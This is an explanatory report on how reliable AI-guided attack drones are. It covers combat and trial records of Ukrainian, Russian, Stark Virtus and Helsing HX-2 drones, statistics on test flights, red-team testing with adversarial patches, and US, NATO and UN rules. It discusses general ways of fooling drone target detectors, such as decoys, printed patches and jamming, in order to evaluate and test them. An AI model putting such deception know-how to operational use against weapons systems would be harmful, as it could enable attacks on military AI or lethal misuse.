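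Some equipment works only in demonstrations. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that he could already show full autonomy in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still far off. Alex Kinash of Vermeer, which makes navigation systems for drones, said at a 2025 conference that nothing that arrives at the front works. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which quotes him, explains that he meant new technology needs rapid adaptation once it gets there. Vermeer's chief executive, Brian Streem, told Euromaidan Press that besides the neural network for matching terrain, 35 other things have to work well.

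### Russian drones

Evidence about Russian drones is weaker still, because most of it comes from developers' announcements, captured wrecks and selected video. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the Lancet-3 had problems with its automatic lock in late 2023 and early 2024. Footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not going after camouflaged targets. According to Breaking Defense, Russia then apparently abandoned the function. That would strongly suggest that it performed poorly, though adding it to the drone may also have been too expensive.

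In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say can finish a strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target. The same month a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones that fly in groups of two to six and select targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports of 30 to 50 launches a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month. There is no matching count of hits, so the success rate can't be estimated from these reports, although the number of launches is large enough for a good estimate.

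A version of the Shahed called the Geran Seeker joined the list in June 2026. OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary. It describes a drone that recognises targets with machine vision and can complete its attack after losing contact with the operator. The summary claims that this makes the drones more effective but gives no success rate. That claim needs the same evidence as a Ukrainian maker's claim of 80%. A seeker can help a drone find, lock onto and hit its target, but only if no interceptor destroys the drone on the way.

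### Why videos and makers' figures look better

Armies and companies publish videos of hits far more readily than videos of misses. If a share $a$ of hits and a share $b$ of misses end up online, and the true success rate is $p$, the share of hits among published videos is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If a unit publishes half of its hits and one in a hundred of its misses, hits make up 93% of its videos when its true success rate is 20%, and more than 99% when the rate is 80%. Someone watching the videos would barely notice this fourfold improvement. Jamming adds to the bias because a drone that loses its link can't send footage of its crash. Jajcay calls the impressive strikes on social media rare exceptions.

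Makers choose which results to announce. A company that supplies several brigades can quote the one with the best results, and that brigade may also have better pilots or less radio interference. CSIS notes that installing terminal guidance sometimes involves replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, and in those cases part of the improvement may come from the camera. The Fourth Law also claims, according to DroneXL, that its module raises mission success by two to five times, a range that covers both a modest gain and a dramatic one. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

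According to the CSIS study, the long-range Lyutyi drone is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. This is the Lyutyi's share of successful attacks, not its success rate, and it could be that high even if most Lyutyis failed, as long as Ukraine launched enough of them. An operator steers the Lyutyi more or less by hand on its final approach, so its record isn't evidence that automatic guidance works.

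Leaks can be biased toward failures, because a competitor or a disappointed official has a reason to disclose a failed trial and keep quiet about a successful one. Most public information about the 2025 purchase trials comes from unnamed people, so it may have this bias.

### Trials of Virtus

Two German start-ups, Stark and Helsing, sell loitering munitions to the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Stark, founded in 2024, makes the Virtus. Helsing, founded in 2021, makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. These are the reported results with a known number of attempts:

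| Drone and place | Attempts | Hits | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya, October 2025 | 2 | 0 | Unnamed people familiar with the exercise |
| Virtus, Munster in Germany, October 2025 | 2 | 0 | Unnamed observers |
| HX-2, Munster, October 2025 | 17 | 17 | Leaked results |
| HX-2, Ukraine, 2025 | 14 | 5 | A Ukrainian document |
| HX-2, Lithuania, 2026 | 17 | 15 | Axios, a news site |

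Stark took four drones to Haraka Storm, the British Army's exercise in Kenya, and launched two, according to Resilience Media, which interviewed more than a dozen people. Both missed by a wide margin. Participants faced temperatures of 35 °C and torrential rain. Insiders told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company left the range early because the tests had gone so badly, according to The Jerusalem Post, which might explain why Stark did not launch the other two drones.

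DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that one Virtus missed its target at Munster by more than 150 metres and crashed in woodland. The fire in Kenya could have caused the miss there only if it started before impact, and reports disagree on whether it did. A source told Resilience Media that a battery burst into flames in mid-air, while Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes the Financial Times as reporting a fire on impact.

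These accounts mainly suggest faults in the airframe, battery or flight control, but a recognition error is also possible, since a drone that homes in on the wrong object also veers off course. Telling the two apart would require the onboard video with the tracker's boxes, or at least a log of the commands.

Stark responded, "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times," according to The Spectator Australia, and described this as its way of testing and developing. Its official statement cited "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", and several competitors also defended the company to Resilience Media. Stark's defence is reasonable for a prototype, and four misses are too few to prove that a drone is useless. But a hundred crashes don't give a failure rate without the number of flights, and an army about to buy the drone needs to know how often the current version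 works.

In December 2025, by contrast, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking officer, Carsten Breuer, said that Virtus and HX-2 had both shown a probability of more than 90% of destroying the target in new tests, according to DroneXL (2025). Footage from the Altmark training centre showed the drones homing in on a truck-sized target. By June 2026 Stark had signed a framework agreement with the Bundeswehr, DroneXL (2026) reports.

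Stark may have repaired the faults in those two months, since engineers can often fix battery or control problems quickly. The Altmark tests may also have been easier. A percentage without the number of launches isn't enough to tell, because two hits in two attempts are also more than 90%. Results for different products should also be kept separate, because the October results from Munster add up to 17 hits in 19 attempts, or 89%, even though one of the drones never hit anything.

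### Trials and combat use of HX-2

HX-2 has a much longer but contradictory record. United24 Media reports a leaked result of 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster, on which the Bundeswehr had declined to comment. According to Europarabct, Helsing itself claims hit rates "close to or at 100 percent" in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and says that written test reports document them. *British troops trial first AI-enabled ground-to-air strike chain in Kenya*, in Defence Industry Europe, describes a successful strike during the British Army's Kenyan exercise in which a ground robot found an armoured target and HX-2 attacked it.

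In Ukraine, HX-2 hit the target in five of 14 deployments, or 36%. Militarnyi's *WELT* takes this figure from a Ukrainian document that the German defence ministry received and the newspaper Die Welt obtained. It attributes most of the losses to the system rather than to Russian air defences, and lists unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the 36% hit rate to Russian jamming instead.

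Both explanations can be partly right, because jamming is one cause of unstable video. RBC-Ukraine reports that three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front had repeatedly cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. Limited target acquisition is the only listed fault that might be a recognition problem, and it could equally be due to a poor camera or a picture that reached the operator too late.

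The 36% figure is also a poor measure of Helsing's recognition software because some of the drones may have been incomplete. Bloomberg cited an internal German military presentation, dated 20 November, according to which some of the drones lacked the components for terminal guidance, mid-flight navigation and visual target acquisition. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* summarises these findings. If any of the 14 drones lacked these components, they could not have continued after losing their link. A Helsing manager also told Janes that Ukraine would not use HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

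The presentation also described launch problems. In one Ukrainian unit's trials, only 25% of the drones took off, according to Razomua's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*, which again relies on Bloomberg. Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone* adds that the slides attributed the failures to mechanical faults in the launcher. Nobody has confirmed that 25% was typical or that the 14 deployments included only drones that took off, but if both are true, 9% of the drones brought to the launch site would have hit a target.

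Helsing said that it was not familiar with the presentation and disputed that HX-2 often failed to take off, Kyiv Post reports. The company expects the test results to carry over to the battlefield, including under jamming. The German defence ministry said that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the document. DW, which visited crews using HX-2 at the front in 2026, notes that Helsing also denies earlier reports of drones that were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off.

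The latest trial also went well. It took place in Lithuania in 2026, during a US Army exercise called Project Flytrap (unrelated to the umbrella attack). United24 Media, citing Axios, reports that 17 HX-2 drones scored 15 hits and two near-misses. Under the looser standard of a "reasonable" radius, the near-misses might count as hits, which would raise the hit rate from 88% to 100%.

The drone hit its target in 32 of 34 attempts across the two trials with known numbers, compared with five of 14 in combat. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Combat probably added causes of failure that are mostly absent from a training range, such as hostile jamming, hurried crews and drones damaged in transport. None of these involves the classifier, and a trial without them mainly tests the last three or four stages of the mission. Helsing may have improved the drone between the Ukrainian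 deployments and the Lithuanian exercise, but this explanation is less likely because the Munster result dates from the same year as the deployments.

The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, underwent a more demanding trial in Ukraine in 2024. It first passed a range test with seven powerful jammers running at once, CSIS reports. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. The flight tested launch, transit and target finding under realistic conditions, but it was a single mission and Shield AI's engineers were there to help.

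## How many tests, and which, establish reliability

A single successful mission, like the V-BAT's in Ukraine, gives almost no information about how often a drone will succeed. A drone that fails 97% of the time still has a 3% chance of succeeding on its first flight. A trial gives better evidence of reliability if it includes more flights and if those flights closely resemble the drone's later use.

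The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the US military and intelligence agencies, distinguishes reliability from robustness. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure under given conditions, while robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Repeated flights measure reliability well, but robustness is harder to measure because testers first have to think of what those circumstances might be.

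### What a number of flights can prove

Suppose a drone hits its target in $x$ of $n$ flights, and every flight has the same unknown chance $p$ of a hit. The exact confidence interval contains every value of $p$ that would not make this result too unlikely. For 95% confidence, its lower end $p_L$ and upper end $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

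Six hits in ten flights fit any true hit rate $p$ between about 26% and 88%. These limits are the rates at which a result at least as high as six hits, for the lower limit, or at least as low, for the upper, would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of trials.

| Result | Observed rate | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
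| 7 of 7 | 100% | 59% to 100% |
| 17 of 17 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

The umbrella attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded in seven of seven attempts with a hand-carried drone, and the HX-2 scored 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster. The first result is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 59%. Flying ten times as many tests narrows the confidence interval only to about a third of its width.

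### Why 59 flights, and why 299

A buyer usually wants to know whether a drone is good enough, for instance whether it succeeds at least 95% of the time. Only the lower end of the interval matters for that claim, so the whole 5% risk of error can go there. A drone with a true success rate of $R$ completes $n$ flights in a row with probability $R^n$. The buyer can claim a rate of at least $R$ with 95% confidence once

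$$R^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

With $R$ = 0.95, the probability of 58 successes in a row is 5.1% and that of 59 is 4.8%, so a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence needs 59 flights without a failure. A claim of 99% reliability at the same confidence needs 299. Dividing 3 by the tolerated failure rate gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.

The buyer can also allow a few failures, but then the test needs more flights:

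| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shortest test, 59 flights without a failure, would reject many good drones. A drone that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing. That chance rises to 76% with 93 flights and one permitted failure, and to 87% with 124 flights and two permitted failures.

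The buyer has to set these rules before the first flight. A drone with a true rate of exactly 95% passes the 59-flight test less than 5% of the time, but if its maker runs the whole test 14 times, it has an even chance of passing at least once. A maker who publishes only the successful run can make a borderline drone look proven, so a buyer should ask for the results of every test, including any the maker stopped early.

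An army can afford to destroy enough cheap drones in testing to establish their reliability. At $400 each, 59 drones cost $23,600 and 299 cost about $120,000, not counting explosives and special sensors. At $35,000 each, the same tests cost about $2.1 million and $10.5 million.

Measuring how often a drone wrongly attacks harmless objects takes a separate and much larger test. To show with 95% confidence that it attacks fewer than one in 1,000, it must encounter 2,995 of them without attacking any. These must be different objects, because a 100-second video of one tractor at 30 frames a second contains 3,000 frames but tests the detector on only one tractor.

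### When the flights have too much in common

All these formulas assume independent flights, which means that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. Ten flights on the same morning share the same light, crew and batch of batteries. If $m$ flights take place on each test day and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical outcomes, $n$ flights provide about as much information as

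$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Sixty flights over six days, with $\rho$ = 0.3, are worth about 16. A perfect record would then support a claim of roughly 83% instead of 95%. Spreading the flights over more days and places would help more than adding flights on the same days.

The formulas also assume stable conditions. Suppose a drone succeeds on 99% of flights in summer and 70% in snow. It has the same 55% chance of passing a summer test as a drone that succeeds on 99% of flights all year. If a quarter of its flights then take place in snow, its overall success rate is about 92%, but the rate for a unit fighting in snow is 70%.

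A software update can invalidate earlier tests. Retraining a detector on a new kind of vehicle may make it worse at recognising an old one, so earlier successes count only if the update can't have affected them. A firm that retrains every two weeks and repeats a 59-flight test each time would need 1,534 flights a year. It makes more sense to run each updated detector on the recorded data and repeat the flights only when the results change.

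An opponent causes a different problem because he chooses the conditions. Suppose he can try 1,000 kinds of deception, and the drone resists 999 of them 99% of the time but the other only 10% of the time. Its average success rate is about 98.9%. A 59-flight test that picks a deception at random for each flight has a 94% chance of never including the one that usually works. An opponent who finds that deception will use it every time, which lowers the drone's success rate to 10%.

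### From recorded data to the field

No single test can measure both rare errors and the behaviour of a whole drone in flight, so engineers use several, usually starting with the cheapest.

Engineers run the detector on recorded, labelled images that it didn't see in training. A computer can process thousands of objects in an afternoon, so this is the most practical way to measure rare errors. Engineers should separate training and test footage by place and date rather than by frame, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical and a detector trained on one will do unrealistically well on the next. Tests on recorded footage are open-loop, meaning the detector's output doesn't affect what it sees next, so they can't show where a drone would fly after a detection error.

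**Simulation.** A simulated drone responds to its own errors. Engineers can repeat an approach exactly and change only the fog, the altitude or a pattern on a roof. Shrestha and colleagues tested roof decals mainly in simulation because researchers can't fully control conditions outdoors. But a simulator contains only what its developers have put into it.

Checking a simulator against reality takes more trials than one might expect. If the decal succeeded as often in reality as in simulation, 12.1% of the time, 21 independent pairs of photographs would still include no successes 7% of the time. Seven independent trials, one for each camera pose the team used, would include none 41% of the time.

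In **hardware-in-the-loop** testing, engineers connect the drone's real onboard computer to a simulator that supplies camera images and sensor readings and receives the motor commands. This can reveal delays, memory faults and dropped frames that would not appear on a fast desktop machine. If the computer slows from 30 to 90 milliseconds per image when it gets hot, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 1.8 metres while it processes each image, instead of 0.6. Engineers can also cut the power briefly to see whether the drone can still decrypt its model. The set-up can't detect a loose lens or a launcher that jams.

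Only range flights test the complete drone, including its airframe, wind resistance and fuse. The range should contain harmless vehicles as well as targets, to show whether the drone attacks the wrong ones. Testers also need to record the stage at which any failed flight went wrong.

Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many flights. Four kinds of weather, two kinds of light and three altitudes make 24 combinations, and 59 flights for each would add up to 1,416. A practical compromise is to use simulation to find the combinations most likely to cause failures and fly those most often. The measured success rate will then be lower than in normal use, unless the testers weight each combination by how often it occurs in normal use.

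In red-team testing, a second group of testers tries to make the drone fail. The team can use decoys, camouflage, jamming or printed patterns and change its method after each flight. Because the team learns from each flight, the flights aren't independent, and the interval formulas don't apply to the overall result. The result also depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the model. Any weakness the team finds is real, but a team that finds none may have missed one.

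After the team has found its best method, it should repeat it unchanged on new flights, because luck can make a useless trick look effective. Suppose a drone fails on 10% of flights anyway, and the team tries ten useless tricks five times each. There is a 57% chance that the drone will fail two or more times with at least one of the tricks. New flights, half of them with a harmless object of the same size in place of the trick, would expose the coincidence.

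Testing a single printed pattern has a similar weakness, because the red team may happen to print a weak one. Computing a patch doesn't always produce an equally strong attack, so Shrestha and colleagues computed each of their two main patches three times from different random starting points.

After drones are fielded, runtime monitors check each one during its flight, while fleet monitoring compares many flights to find out whether the success rate has changed. If tests indicated a 5% failure rate, an army should expect about three failures in 60 flights. Eight or more would occur by chance only 1% of the time, so eight failures are a good reason to look for a new jammer, a faulty batch or a bad update.

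Reliability is difficult to measure in war because a jammed drone often can't report what happened to it. Suppose an army launches 60 drones, learns the outcome of 40 and counts 36 successes. The success rate among reported flights is 90%. If all 20 silent drones failed, the true rate is 60%, and if all succeeded, it is 93%. The army can't narrow this range without other evidence, such as pictures from a reconnaissance drone.

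### What the United States requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They cover armed drones that select their own targets and semi-autonomous ones that attack a target chosen by a person, so they include most forms of terminal guidance. They do not cover unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

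The directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A range flight against an undefended truck wouldn't be enough. Weapons with AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so in practice it has to end the attack.

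The directive also requires the armed services to test modifications made after the first operational tests, and to monitor whether a change in the design or surroundings calls for more testing. Weapons that select their own targets generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A new version needs further approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

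Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval, and neither do some supervised defensive systems that attack only equipment. Senior officials therefore don't have to review a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked, but the drone must still pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

The directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" or set a minimum number of test flights, and it gives an under secretary the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two programmes could both claim to comply, one after ten flights and the other after 299. A single minimum for every weapon would make little sense, since a wrong attack by an anti-tank drone can do more harm than one by an interceptor over empty fields. But each programme could state its claimed success rate, confidence level and test conditions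 so that outsiders could compare them.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive sets goals for AI, such as the requirement on adversarial attacks, but leaves guidance on testing methods to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters made it adaptable to new technology.

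NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The update was therefore due by 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public yet. A new text could strengthen or weaken the 2023 requirements.

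The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials have to review the methods before any are published, and parts may stay classified. The White House wants a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it.

Some senators want to write part of the directive into law so that the Pentagon couldn't change it by itself. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. When NOTUS reported this in June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Incident reports would be especially useful if they included the number of flights, since five failures in 20 flights call for a very different response from five in 2,000.

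### Whether programmes follow the rules

Under the directive, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the development of standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. A smaller staff can check fewer test plans, but the cut alone doesn't show that any particular drone went into service without enough testing.

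KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

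The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so these ten may not be typical. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some were at an early stage, when officials may not have settled on a monitoring plan. The principles come from guidance in a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, so a project that departs from them doesn't necessarily violate the directive. Still, a team that leaves monitoring until the end may find that its drone doesn't record the data the team needs.

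In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its responsible AI division to hire ten people, but in February 2026 only three of those posts were filled. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define more clearly what its AI oversight office has to do.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deceiving AI. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ran from around 2020 to 2024 and funded research on defences and ways to test them. Its public results include Armory, software for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and further development of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of published attacks and defences that IBM started. With shared tools, a second team can repeat a test and check whether a defence also works against attacks its inventors didn't choose.

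GARD also supported APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The researchers found it very hard to keep a patch effective in uncontrolled surroundings. They could still make detectors report objects that weren't there, mostly when they knew the model and sometimes when they didn't. But they photographed the patches from the ground and aimed to create false objects rather than hide real vehicles. The results support the general finding that printing weakens an attack, but they don't show how often an attack on a drone would succeed.

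SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) started in 2025 and deals with complete military systems. DARPA wants it to create a model red team to test AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft with physical deception, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI model itself. This is close to the testing against adaptive adversaries that Directive 3000.09 requires. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any success rates from SABER, and it has a reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of successful attacks would also help an opponent.

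### NATO and the United Nations

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a reliability principle almost identical to the Pentagon's. Both call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO adds that this can include established NATO or national certification procedures, which may bring in an examiner from outside the programme. Testing drones only within the defined uses has a drawback, because an opponent will try to create situations that the designers didn't define. The American definition of robustness is more demanding in this respect because it includes circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.

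At the United Nations, a group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The guiding principles it adopted in 2019 make risk assessment and mitigation part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons technology, but don't specify a success rate or a number of trials. The group's later mandate, to draft elements of a possible agreement, runs until 2026. An agreed failure rate would be hard to verify, because a government would have to show others its test data, including the conditions in which its weapons fail. Governments could more easily agree to disclose how they test, for instance whether they use a red team and repeat the tests after each update.
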